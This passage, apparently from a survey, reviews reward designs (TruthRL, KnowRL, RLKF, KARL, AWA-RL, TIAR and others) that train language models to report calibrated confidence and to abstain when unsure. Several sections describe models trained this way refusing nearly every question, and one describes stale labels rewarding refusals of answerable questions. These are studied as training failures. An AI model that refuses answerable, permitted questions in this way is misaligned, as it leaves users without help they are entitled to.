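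Their alternative, DCPO, bases the advantage for the reasoning and the answer on correctness alone. The tokens that state the confidence get a separate advantage, based on the distance between that confidence and a target. The target is a weighted mix of the answer's own outcome and the share of right answers in its group. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR. Without separate advantages, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error doubled to 0.258. With only the group's share as the target, accuracy held at 60.5% but calibration error rose to 0.209. Like the target for P(IK), the group's share is the same for every answer to a question.

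DCPO scores reported confidence by its absolute error from the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the target gives equal weight to whether the answer is correct and to the model's accuracy on the question, and the model is right 30% of the time but can't tell which answers are right. The target is then 65% for a right answer and 15% for a wrong one, and the model minimises its average error by reporting 15%, even though its accuracy is 30%. Ma and colleagues' theorem that their approach leads to calibrated reports assumes a strictly proper rule, so it does not cover the reward they used.

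Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep a single reward but also ask the model for its confidence r in its reasoning. They subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward. This penalty is a multiple of (q − r)² when the answer is right and a multiple of r² when it is wrong. The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests, with calibration error in brackets.

| Model | Correctness | RLCR | RL-ARC |
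|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% (0.40) | 54.8% (0.22) | 56.5% (0.18) |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% (0.32) | 66.0% (0.16) | 66.1% (0.15) |
| Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 59.5% (0.35) | 52.1% (0.29) | 56.7% (0.25) |

RLCR thus lowered accuracy by anywhere from less than one point to more than seven, depending on the model. RL-ARC recovered much of the loss on two of the three models and improved calibration on all of them. Lee and Lee attribute these improvements to the information in the model's confidence about its reasoning. But the formula also lowers the stated confidence that maximizes expected reward. If both multiples are 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 40%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this push towards caution, which suits models that are still overconfident after training.

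### Stated confidence and internal confidence

A model's stated confidence can also fail to match how consistently it gives the same answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) calls a confidence report faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence, estimated from the agreement among sampled answers. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in all twenty samples is faithful if it states 100% confidence, but that report would receive the maximum Brier penalty because the answer is wrong.

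Their method, RLMF, rewards faithfulness together with correctness, ordinary calibration and the right format. It also uses the model's judgement of its own reports:

1. The model answers and states a confidence after each sentence.
2. A program finds the share F of sentences whose stated confidence is close to the internal one.
3. The model estimates that share, giving a number G.
4. The program computes Z = 1 − (G − F)², which is 1 for a perfect estimate.
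5. If the response is more faithful than the group's average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z.

If three of four sentences are faithful and the model's estimate is 95%, Z is 0.96 and the multiplier is 1.96. With an estimate of 25%, the multiplier would still be 1.75. Most of the extra weight therefore comes from above-average faithfulness, and the accuracy of the model's estimate makes a smaller difference.

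Liu and colleagues report that RLMF improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning while preserving accuracy. Another language model turns the confidence numbers into phrases that express doubt in a style suited to the reader, so changing the style doesn't require new training. Human raters preferred this wording to the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average.

A faithful confidence report helps a reader see how settled the model is on an answer. It is a weaker basis for refusal, because a model with a consistent misconception will faithfully report high confidence in it. This is presumably one reason to keep correctness and ordinary calibration in the reward.

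### From a report to a refusal

The RLCR reward alone gives a model no reason to refuse. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and earns at most 0, while a guess with probability p of being correct earns p² on average if the model reports its confidence accurately. At a 20% chance of being correct, that is 0.04, so a model trained this way should keep guessing and report 20% confidence. That report becomes a refusal only when someone applies a threshold t to it, for example with a program that shows "I don't know" if the confidence is below t.

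Wu and colleagues use this arrangement after trying, without success, to put the threshold in the prompt during training. With a threshold of 50% on BeyondAIME, they counted how often the program either showed a right answer or withheld a wrong one. The share was 78.2% for the Brier-trained model and 79.7% for the value network. It was only 38.8% for the correctness-trained model, whose stated confidence was so high that the program withheld almost nothing. For comparison, withholding every answer would have been the right decision on about 60 of the 100 problems.

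Keeping the threshold outside the model lets each user choose it without new training. A user for whom one wrong answer cancels out three right ones should set it at 75%, because t/(1 − t) is then 3. The threshold works as intended only if the model's confidence is well calibrated. If answers at 75% confidence are right only half the time, this user would be better off with refusals at that level.

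## Fixed payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and refusals

A developer can build a confidence threshold into training instead of applying one to the model's stated confidence. The model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer, where L is a penalty the developer chooses. With L = 0, this is the correctness reward, under which a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

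### Where the threshold comes from

If an answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

while refusing earns 0. Answering is the better choice when

p > L/(1 + L)

The threshold is 50% for L = 1, 80% for L = 4 and 90% for L = 9. A model with an 85% chance of being right scores an average of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 by answering when L = 1, and 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25 when L = 4. When L = 9, the average is 0.85 − 9 × 0.15 = −0.50, so the model should refuse.

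C. K. Chow published the general rule in 1970 for systems that sort inputs into classes. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that if the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a refusal, the system should refuse whenever its most likely class has a probability of 1 − c or less. Compared with a right answer, a refusal here loses 1 and an error loses 1 + L. Dividing both by 1 + L gives c = 1/(1 + L), so the threshold 1 − c is L/(1 + L).

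Only the differences between the payoffs matter, so one formula covers any three numbers:

threshold = (refusal payoff − wrong payoff) / (right payoff − wrong payoff)

If a refusal earns the same reward as a right answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 100%. *Learning When Not to Answer* (2019), an early study of question answering over a network of linked facts, reports that a system trained with these equal rewards learned to give "no answer" every time. The remedy was a positive reward for right answers, a neutral one for refusals and a negative one for errors.

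A user can also state the required accuracy t, which sets the penalty at L = t/(1 − t), so a requirement of 99% means a penalty of 99. Wu and colleagues start from this scoring scheme, and Kalai and colleagues call the requirement a confidence target. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies an 80% target to commercial products that answer questions from a company's documents. The products are not told about the penalty, because the aim is to measure how readily they refuse to answer when used as sold.

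### The decision as the confidence signal

The model never states its confidence under this reward. If it has learned the rule for L = 4, an answer means that its chance of being right is at least 80%, and a refusal means that the chance is lower. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only has to determine whether the probability is above or below the threshold. The drawback is that, with a threshold of 80%, a user can't tell an answer with an 88% chance of being right from one with a 96% chance, or apply a stricter threshold later.

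GRPO doesn't need a confidence number either. In the earlier group of five answers, with one right, three wrong and one "I don't know", L = 1 gives a mean reward of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The right answer then gets an advantage of 1.75, each wrong answer gets −0.75, and the refusal gets +0.5, up from −0.5 under the correctness reward. If three answers are right and one is wrong, the mean is +0.4 and the refusal's advantage is −0.5.

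A refusal earns 0, so its advantage is positive exactly when the group's mean reward is negative. This happens when the share of right answers among the attempts is below L/(1 + L). The success rate of the model's samples therefore serves as a confidence estimate.

### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues used L = 1 in TruthRL. They trained models on CRAG and tested them on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions (NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue). The models answered from memory in one setting and with retrieved documents in the prompt in the other. Every prompt allowed "I don't know", and a larger Llama model judged the answers.

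The comparison covers several other training methods. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the reference answers. R-Tuning does the same, but replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" on questions the model got wrong in all 256 samples. RFT uses the model's own reasoning to reach either the right answer or a refusal. RLHF trains on human preferences, and RLKF is an earlier reinforcement-learning method for refusing unknown questions. The table gives averages over the four test sets, with retrieval. Truthfulness is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

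| Training | Llama3.1-8B: truthfulness | Errors | Accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: truthfulness | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.4 | 54.1% | 37.7% | −7.9 | 46.5% | 38.6% |
| Fine-tuning | −17.8 | 58.9% | 41.1% | −18.2 | 59.1% | 40.9% |
| RFT | −15.8 | 53.5% | 37.7% | 11.0 | 30.2% | 41.1% |
| R-Tuning | −8.7 | 48.8% | 40.1% | 2.1 | 35.6% | 37.7% |
| RLHF | −6.6 | 49.6% | 42.9% | −3.8 | 45.6% | 41.8% |
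| RLKF | 1.6 | 35.4% | 37.0% | 12.6 | 18.7% | 31.3% |
| Correctness reward | 4.5 | 47.7% | 52.2% | −2.3 | 50.1% | 47.9% |
| TruthRL | 25.6 | 18.8% | 44.4% | 23.1 | 14.6% | 37.6% |

Compared with the correctness reward, TruthRL lowers accuracy by 7.8 points on Llama and 10.3 on Qwen, and lowers errors by 28.9 and 35.5 points. For Llama, the trade is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter (7.8/28.9) of the reward for a right one. Without retrieval, accuracy falls by 5.7 points on Llama and 10.0 on Qwen, while errors fall by 42.8 and 57.7 points.

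TruthRL mostly refuses the questions it should. With retrieval, the correctness-trained Llama answered almost every question, while TruthRL refused 37%. On net, only about a fifth of those refusals replaced a right answer, well under the 50% above which answering would have earned more reward than refusing. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, TruthRL refused 84.5% and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the correctness-trained model was wrong nearly every time.

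On CRAG, truthfulness rose by 22.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B but only 10.9 for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, which started from a higher level.

The method also needs an accurate grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers during training with simple matching rules, Llama refused about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. Strict matching probably marks so many right answers as wrong that the apparent chance of success falls below 50%.

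### Raising the penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, train a separate model for each of several penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Their cleanest test uses Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which each character always lies or always tells the truth. After training with no penalty, Qwen3-1.7B was right on 84% of the puzzles it answered. This rose to 95% with L = 1, 97% with L = 2 and over 99% with L = 10, but with L = 20 the model refused every puzzle.

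They repeated the test with Qwen3.5-4B on the harder MATH problems and with Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

| L | Threshold | MATH: right / wrong / refused (%) | Right when answering | MedMCQA: right / wrong / refused (%) | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1 | 88.6% | 50.1 / 49.9 / 0.0 | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 | 93.3% | 31.9 / 21.9 / 46.2 | 59.3% |
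| 2 | 67% | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 | 93.4% | 15.9 / 5.2 / 78.9 | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 | 94.0% | 6.3 / 0.9 / 92.8 | 87.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4 | 95.8% | refuses 99.6% | – |

Caution reduces the share of questions answered far more on the medical questions, which mostly test knowledge. With L = 5, the MATH model still answers 87% of problems, while the medical model answers 7% of questions. Under its own payoffs, the medical model scores about 1.6 points per hundred questions, hardly more than if it always refused.

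To check whether the refused questions were ones the model was likely to get wrong, Mohamadi and colleagues gave them to the model trained without a penalty. On the 154 MATH problems that the L = 1 model mostly refused, the unpenalised model got 33.6% right, compared with 88.5% overall. The gap was much narrower on MedMCQA, with 37.6% right on the refused questions and 50.1% overall. Accuracy on the refused questions was below the 50% threshold on both datasets, so refusing was the better choice on average, but the medical model was much worse at identifying the questions it would get wrong.

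They also compared their models with an RLCR-trained model that refuses whenever its stated confidence is below L/(1 + L). The two approaches were about equal on MATH with L = 0, and direct training did better as the penalty rose. With L = 10, direct training gave 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong answers, against 42.7% and 2.6% for RLCR, a lead of 18.6 points in average payoff. Lowering the RLCR model's cut-off from 91% to 83% gave 80.9% right and 5.8% wrong answers, which would raise its payoff at L = 10 and shrink the lead to about 12 points. A developer could therefore recover some of the difference without retraining by tuning the cut-off on test questions.

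Stating the penalty in the prompt does not replace training with it, at least for older models. Mohamadi and colleagues prompted eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stated penalty of 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. None of them refused any of 1,273 medical questions at any penalty. However, GPT-4o refused 4.9% of graduate-level science questions with no stated penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100 points.

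Models with different penalties can also be used in sequence. The strictest model tries first, and each refusal passes the question to a more lenient one. On MATH, this gave 90.0% right answers with 1.58 attempts per problem, close to the 91.1% from a majority vote over 16 attempts. But the last model has no penalty and almost never refuses, so the sequence gave wrong answers on 10.0% of problems. Stopping before that model gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong answers, hardly different from the L = 1 model alone.

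### Changing what a refusal earns

A developer can instead keep the penalty fixed and vary the reward for refusing. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives 2 for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at two thirds. It also rewards correct formatting and reasoning whose claims match a knowledge base. The paper then tests a reward of −1 for refusing, the same as for an error, which lowers the threshold to zero.

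The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with 300 questions from each test.

| Training | SimpleQA: wrong / refused (%) | Chinese SimpleQA: wrong / refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 / 20.3 | 68.3 / 25.7 |
| KnowRL | 57.7 / 40.7 | 58.3 / 35.0 |
| KnowRL, refusal earns −1 | 78.7 / 20.3 | 84.3 / 8.7 |
| Answer payoffs and format reward only | 60.7 / 37.3 | 41.0 / 55.0 |

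Without the bonus for refusing, the improvement on SimpleQA disappeared and errors on the Chinese test rose well above their starting level. The payoffs for answers and refusals seem to have produced most of the gains, since dropping the reward for factual reasoning (last row) made little difference on SimpleQA and improved the refusals on the Chinese test.

Even without the bonus, refusals rose early in training before falling. Ren and colleagues attribute the rise to the penalty for wrong answers, but this is doubtful because refusals received the same penalty.

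In theory, full KnowRL training should have led the model to answer only when it was at least two-thirds sure, but it attempted 59% of the SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 3% of those attempts right.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for a refusal. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing when the probability of being right is above (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models on MedMCQA with four values of r.

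| r | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / refused (%) | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

A small change in r moved Granite from answering nearly every question to refusing most of them, while Qwen, which was more accurate, changed gradually. *KARL* (2026) reports that training with fixed payoffs often ends in constant refusal, as Granite's did at r = 0.3.

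The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Before training, Qwen with a refusal option got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong, a score of 38.1 with payoffs of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. After training on those payoffs, it scored 28.7. A drop of that size could be chance, but the study gives no good evidence that training improved Qwen with these payoffs.

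On MATH, Granite refused only 0.03% of problems before training. Reinforcement learning with r = −0.25 raised its accuracy but left refusals at zero, presumably because there were almost none to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained Granite to imitate a set of answers in which a random 30% had been replaced with "I don't know". Reinforcement learning with r = −0.5 then gave 35% right answers, 26% wrong ones and 39% refusals, compared with about 50% right and 50% wrong for the original model. Choosing the imitation examples based on what the model had got wrong gave worse results, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of refusals in that training data, about 60%.

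*TIAR* (2026) argues against any single payoff for refusals, because a single payoff keeps the threshold the same however hard the questions are. It proposes a reward that varies by question.

### How the score's weight on refusals changes the ranking

A score that includes a weight for refusals can make almost any refusal rate look good. Wei and colleagues use

score = right + w × refused − wrong

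with w = 0 as the default. Since the three shares add up to 1, this equals

w + (1 − w) × right − (1 + w) × wrong

For w below 1, it ranks models exactly as a penalty of L = (1 + w)/(1 − w) would. A weight of 0.5 means L = 3, and a weight of −1 means L = 0, which ranks models by accuracy alone. Choosing w therefore means deciding how heavily to penalize errors, and it can determine which model ranks first.

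Wei and colleagues varied both the refusal payoff in training and the weight in the score. The following scores combine their results for Llama with retrieval on CRAG.

| Policy | w = −1 (L = 0) | w = −0.5 (L = 1/3) | w = 0 (L = 1) | w = 0.5 (L = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 20.6 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL, refusal earns 0 | 13.2 | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| TruthRL, refusal earns 0.5 | 1.0 | 17.9 | 34.7 | 51.6 |
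| Refusing every question | −100 | −50 | 0 | 50 |

Wei and colleagues report that TruthRL scores highest when refusals are given a weight w of −0.5, 0 or 0.5, but their comparison leaves out both the correctness-trained model and constant refusal. At w = 0.5, a program that always prints "I don't know" scores higher than TruthRL. They also conclude that 0 is the best training payoff for refusals, but they judged this using the score with the same value, w = 0, and the more cautious model scores higher at w = 0.5.

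The ranking of the models from Mohamadi and colleagues also reverses when errors are penalized. On MATH, the model trained without a penalty averages 0.89 points per problem when errors lose no points, compared with 0.64 for the L = 10 model. When each error loses 10 points, the model trained without a penalty averages −0.20 and the L = 10 model averages 0.39.

Public rankings face the same difficulty. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, and notes that a model that refused every question would have placed fourth among its 36 models. Scores also depend on what counts as a refusal. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents hold back from actions they shouldn't take, and fails an agent that holds back without telling the user. Giving full credit in those cases would raise Kimi K2.5's score by 24.1 points.

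The objection doesn't apply when one model gives both more right answers and fewer wrong ones than another, because it then scores higher whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. On CRAG with retrieval, TruthRL gets 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, compared with 48.8% and 43.5% for the untrained Llama. The correctness-trained model gets more right than TruthRL (60.3%) but also more wrong (39.5%), so the choice between those two depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

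## Letting measured confidence decide when refusal pays

A fixed reward for "I don't know" is the same whether the model usually gets the question right or has never got it right. A developer can instead sample the model's answers to estimate whether it knows the answer, and favour refusal only where it doesn't.

### Preference pairs from the model's own answers

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, did this with a method called RLKF (reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback):

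1. Llama-2-Chat-7B answers each training question several times, and a program checks the answers.
2. The program builds one preference pair per question. If every sample is right, it prefers a right answer to a refusal. If only some are right, it prefers a right answer to a wrong one. If none is right, it prefers a refusal to a wrong answer. Where the samples contain no refusal, the program takes one from a list of 50 that ChatGPT wrote.
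3. A reward model trains on general data about helpful responses and then on these pairs, with the loss −log σ(R(preferred) − R(other)).
4. PPO trains Llama to earn high scores from the reward model.

Together, the pairs rank a refusal above an error and below a right answer. A question with 2 right answers in 16 samples provides no direct information about refusing, because its pair contains no refusal.

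Most of the data were synthetic arithmetic problems, with 10,000 for the reward model, 3,000 for PPO and 1,000 for testing. Xu and colleagues added 3,000 problems from GSM8K without their answers, so they used agreement among samples in place of correctness. If more than half the samples give the same answer, the pair favours answering, and if fewer do, it favours refusing. They also applied the method to 20,000 TriviaQA questions.

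| Llama-2-Chat-7B | Arithmetic: right / wrong / refused (%) | GSM8K: right / wrong / refused (%) | TriviaQA: right / wrong / refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 36.1 / 59.4 / 4.5 | 24.6 / 73.8 / 1.6 | 58.9 / 38.8 / 2.3 |
| Cautious system prompt | 24.1 / 31.0 / 44.9 | 10.4 / 35.7 / 53.9 | 42.4 / 36.3 / 21.3 |
| PPO with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1 | 27.6 / 32.4 / 40.0 | 8.6 / 40.4 / 51.0 | – |
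| RLKF | 31.9 / 11.9 / 56.2 | 17.0 / 40.4 / 42.6 | 50.1 / 18.1 / 31.8 |

On arithmetic, RLKF gave more right answers and far fewer wrong ones than PPO with fixed rewards, so it scores higher whatever the penalty for an error. With the cautious prompt alone, Llama refused easy and hard problems at similar rates. After RLKF, it refused fewer of the easy ones (addition and subtraction) and many more of the hard ones (multiplication and division).

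The GSM8K result is weaker, probably because the reward model was less accurate there. It picked the preferred response in 67% of GSM8K test pairs, compared with 84% for arithmetic and 50% by chance. Sampling ten answers at test time and refusing when they disagreed gave 20.1% right and 22.9% wrong on GSM8K, better than RLKF on both counts. This method takes ten times as much computation per question, but its better results suggest that RLKF taught the model to use only part of the information in whether its answers agree.

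### Adding internal states

*Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes another method with the same name. It also trains a reward model and then uses PPO, but its labels draw on the model's hidden states. The labelling tool, DreamCatcher, adds up a probe's prediction of whether the model knows the answer, the agreement among the model's samples, and two measures of similarity to the correct answer. For questions with mixed results, it ranks a right answer first, an admission of uncertainty second and a wrong answer last, so the reward model learns about refusing from these questions too.

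The probes were more than 85% accurate in most tests, but those tests covered only clear cases, where all five sampled answers scored high or all five scored low. DreamCatcher also counts a response as correct if its total score is above the median, so about half the responses count as wrong however much the model knows.

Scores on TruthfulQA rose for four of five models, with the largest gain from 43.7% to 49.1%. Liang and colleagues report no refusal rates, so their results don't show whether the models learned to refuse the right questions.

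### Rewarding "sure" and "unsure"

Both RLKF methods label whole questions, whereas An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, score each answer separately. Their method, FiSCoRe, has the model write an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as a refusal. GRPO samples ten responses, and a smaller model groups the answers by meaning. A response earns the confidence reward if it ends in "sure" and its group has at least five members, or if it ends in "unsure" and its group has fewer.

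If six responses say "Canberra", three say "Sydney" and one says "Melbourne", the reward favours responses that sound sure of Canberra or unsure of Sydney. Semantic entropy can't make this distinction because it gives only one value per question. Like other rewards based on agreement, this one would favour a wrong answer if most responses gave it, so FiSCoRe adds a reward for matching the correct answer.

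An and Xu trained Llama3-8B on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank factual questions, and compared FiSCoRe with a GRPO method based on semantic entropy. Their main score combines how well a model keeps answering questions it originally got right with how well it refuses those it originally got wrong. FiSCoRe scored 74.3 on ParaRel, against 73.9 for the entropy method, and 70.8 on TriviaQA, against 65.0. With a Qwen model, FiSCoRe scored lower on ParaRel but higher on the three other datasets. An and Xu attribute FiSCoRe's gains to its finer signal. The reward for correct answers probably helped too, since Llama's accuracy on ParaRel rose from 48.8% to 59.4% with FiSCoRe and fell to 35.1% with the entropy method.

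### Changing the payoff question by question

Other methods keep "I don't know" as an explicit response and adjust its payoff to the model's success on each question.

*KARL* checks whether any answer in the current GRPO group is right. If so, right answers earn 1, and wrong answers and refusals earn −1. If none is right, refusals earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, train a search agent, a model that looks things up in several steps before answering. Their method, AWA-RL, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and

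refusal reward = 1 − p^γ

where p is the model's success rate on that question, measured before this training. The "courage" factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values make refusing less attractive. At γ = 1, the reward is simply 1 minus the success rate. A further term lowers the refusal reward when the whole batch contains more refusals than the success rates predict, and raises it when there are fewer.

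*TIAR* builds on TruthRL's fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Under these, an attempt with probability p of being right has an average reward of 2p − 1, so TIAR values a refusal at the negative of that, 1 − 2p. It estimates p from the non-refusals in the current group.

Suppose a group of 16 samples contains 2 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 4 refusals, so 2/12 of the attempts succeed. With fixed payoffs, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, which gives a refusal an advantage of 0.5/0.71 = 0.71. The table compares this with the confidence-based rewards, assuming AWA-RL's earlier measurement also gave 2/12 and leaving out AWA-RL's batch term.

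| Reward for a refusal | Advantage: right | Advantage: wrong | Advantage: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 2.12 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| KARL: −1, because a right answer appeared | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| AWA-RL with γ = 0.2: 0.30 | 2.44 | −0.61 | 0.31 |
| 1 − 2p = 0.67, put into the reward | 1.54 | −0.77 | 1.15 |
| TIAR: 0.67, added after normalisation | 2.12 | −0.71 | 1.37 |

KARL discourages refusing this question, while the other rewards encourage it to different degrees. The last two rows show why TIAR adds its term after group normalisation. Including 1 − 2p in the reward raises the group's mean and standard deviation, which cuts the advantage of the rare right answers from 2.12 to 1.54. In *TIAR*'s experiments, this lowered accuracy by 0.76 points compared with fixed payoffs.

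These rewards also imply different confidence thresholds. TIAR's threshold is 50%, the same as with fixed rewards, because 1 − 2p exceeds 2p − 1 only when p is below one half. However, TIAR's incentive to refuse or answer grows as p moves away from 50%. AWA-RL's threshold is also 50% at γ = 1, but about 25% at γ = 0.2.

KARL's threshold depends on the group size. In a group of eight where the other seven samples all attempt an answer, a refusal earns 1 only if all seven are wrong. Before normalisation, refusing then pays better than answering when

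(1 − p)⁷ > p

which holds for p below about 20%. In groups of four, the threshold is about 32%.

### How well the adjusted payoffs work

KARL trains in two stages. In the first, half the questions use the ordinary correctness reward and half use KARL's reward, so that accuracy can grow before refusals dominate. In the second, all questions use KARL's reward. The table gives results on NaturalQuestions, the dataset KARL trained on.

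| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: right / wrong / refused (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: right / wrong / refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Correctness reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Fixed payoffs of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

KARL gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the untrained models. Compared with training on fixed payoffs, it gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, as expected from its lower threshold for answering. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, KARL scores 26.0 against 23.4 for fixed payoffs on Llama, but only 2.1 against 6.8 on Qwen. Its advantage therefore comes partly from being less cautious.

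Without the first stage, Llama got 36.0% of questions right and refused 50.0%. When the first stage used only the correctness reward, refusals disappeared, and the second stage couldn't bring them back because there were none to reinforce. The training questions also have to include hard ones. When trained on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, Llama learned to refuse only 0.5% of test questions.

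*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that this kind of reward can target errors. It also rewards refusals only when no answer in the group is right, using groups of 16, and has the model judge its reasoning before it answers. On GSM8K, adding the refusal reward to a version with that self-check cut wrong answers from 14.8% to 8.8%, while right answers fell only from 85.2% to 85.0%. Huang, Yu and colleagues then sampled 64 responses to each test question. Depending on the dataset, 78% to 83% of the questions the model refused had no right answer among the 64, and the model refused 66% to 73% of all questions with no right answer.

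Zhang and colleagues tested AWA-RL on questions that require several searches, using a Qwen2.5-7B agent that had first imitated a larger model's searches.

| Refusal reward | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

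AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 gave 4.1 points more correct answers than a fixed reward of 0.2, with almost the same error rate. With γ = 1, its advantage over a similarly cautious fixed reward was small, because it gave 2.0 points more correct answers but also 1.8 points more wrong ones.

The difference was larger when training began without the imitation stage. With a fixed refusal reward of just 0.05, the model refused 99.9% of questions, while with AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 it answered 45.9% correctly and refused 24.6%. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from measuring success on each question and how much comes from the batch term, which directly discourages excess refusals.

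TIAR's gains are the least certain. According to the paper's abstract, TIAR has the best refusal scores in five of the six categories of AbstentionBench, a set of tests made up largely of unanswerable questions. But in the paper's table, which shows one dataset per category, TIAR has the sole best score on one dataset with Llama and two with Qwen. It beat fixed rewards on 17 of 31 datasets in a single training run, a margin that could easily be chance.

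### Answer keys and stale estimates

Almost all of these methods need correct answers during training, though not afterwards.

| Method | Evidence that the model knows the answer | Time of measurement | Needs correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLKF, Xu and colleagues | Right answers among samples, or agreement | Before PPO | Yes, except for GSM8K |
| RLKF, Liang and colleagues | Probe, agreement, similarity to the correct answer | Before PPO | Yes |
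| FiSCoRe | Size of the answer's group | During training | Only for the accuracy reward |
| KARL and REIN | Any right answer in the group | During training | Yes |
| AWA-RL | Success rate | Before this training | Yes |
| TIAR | Success rate among attempts | During training | Yes |

An estimate made before training can become outdated as the model learns to answer the question. Suppose its success rate was 2/12 when AWA-RL measured it and has since risen to 75%. At γ = 1, a refusal still earns 0.83, more than the 0.75 an attempt earns on average, so training encourages the model to refuse a question it now usually gets right. At γ = 0.2, a refusal earns only 0.30, so answering has the higher expected reward. The batch term can worsen the problem because it compares the current number of refusals with the number expected from the old success rates. If the model has improved and refuses less,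 the term raises the reward for refusing.

*KARL* argues generally against using labels from before training, and the model's abilities do change during training. In its experiments, the correctness reward raised Llama's share of right answers from 38.7% to 56.3%. But nobody has isolated the harm that stale labels do. KARL outperforms two methods that use them, but R-Tuning trains by imitation and the version of RLKF it was compared with trains by DPO, so the age of the labels isn't the only difference. A fair test would run KARL's own reward with frozen labels and with updated ones. Staleness probably matters less for the original RLKF, whose training mainly taught Llama when to refuse and didn't raise its accuracy above what it was without a system prompt.

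Measuring confidence during training keeps the estimates current but makes them noisier, because each one relies on a small group of attempts. A model that is right on one attempt in six will give no right answer in eight attempts about 23% of the time, and KARL then rewards refusing. In *KARL*'s experiments, cutting the group size from eight to four lowered right answers from 42.7% to 32.2% and raised refusals from 40.6% to 56.8%. Increasing it from eight to 16 changed little.

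### Gaining by appearing ignorant

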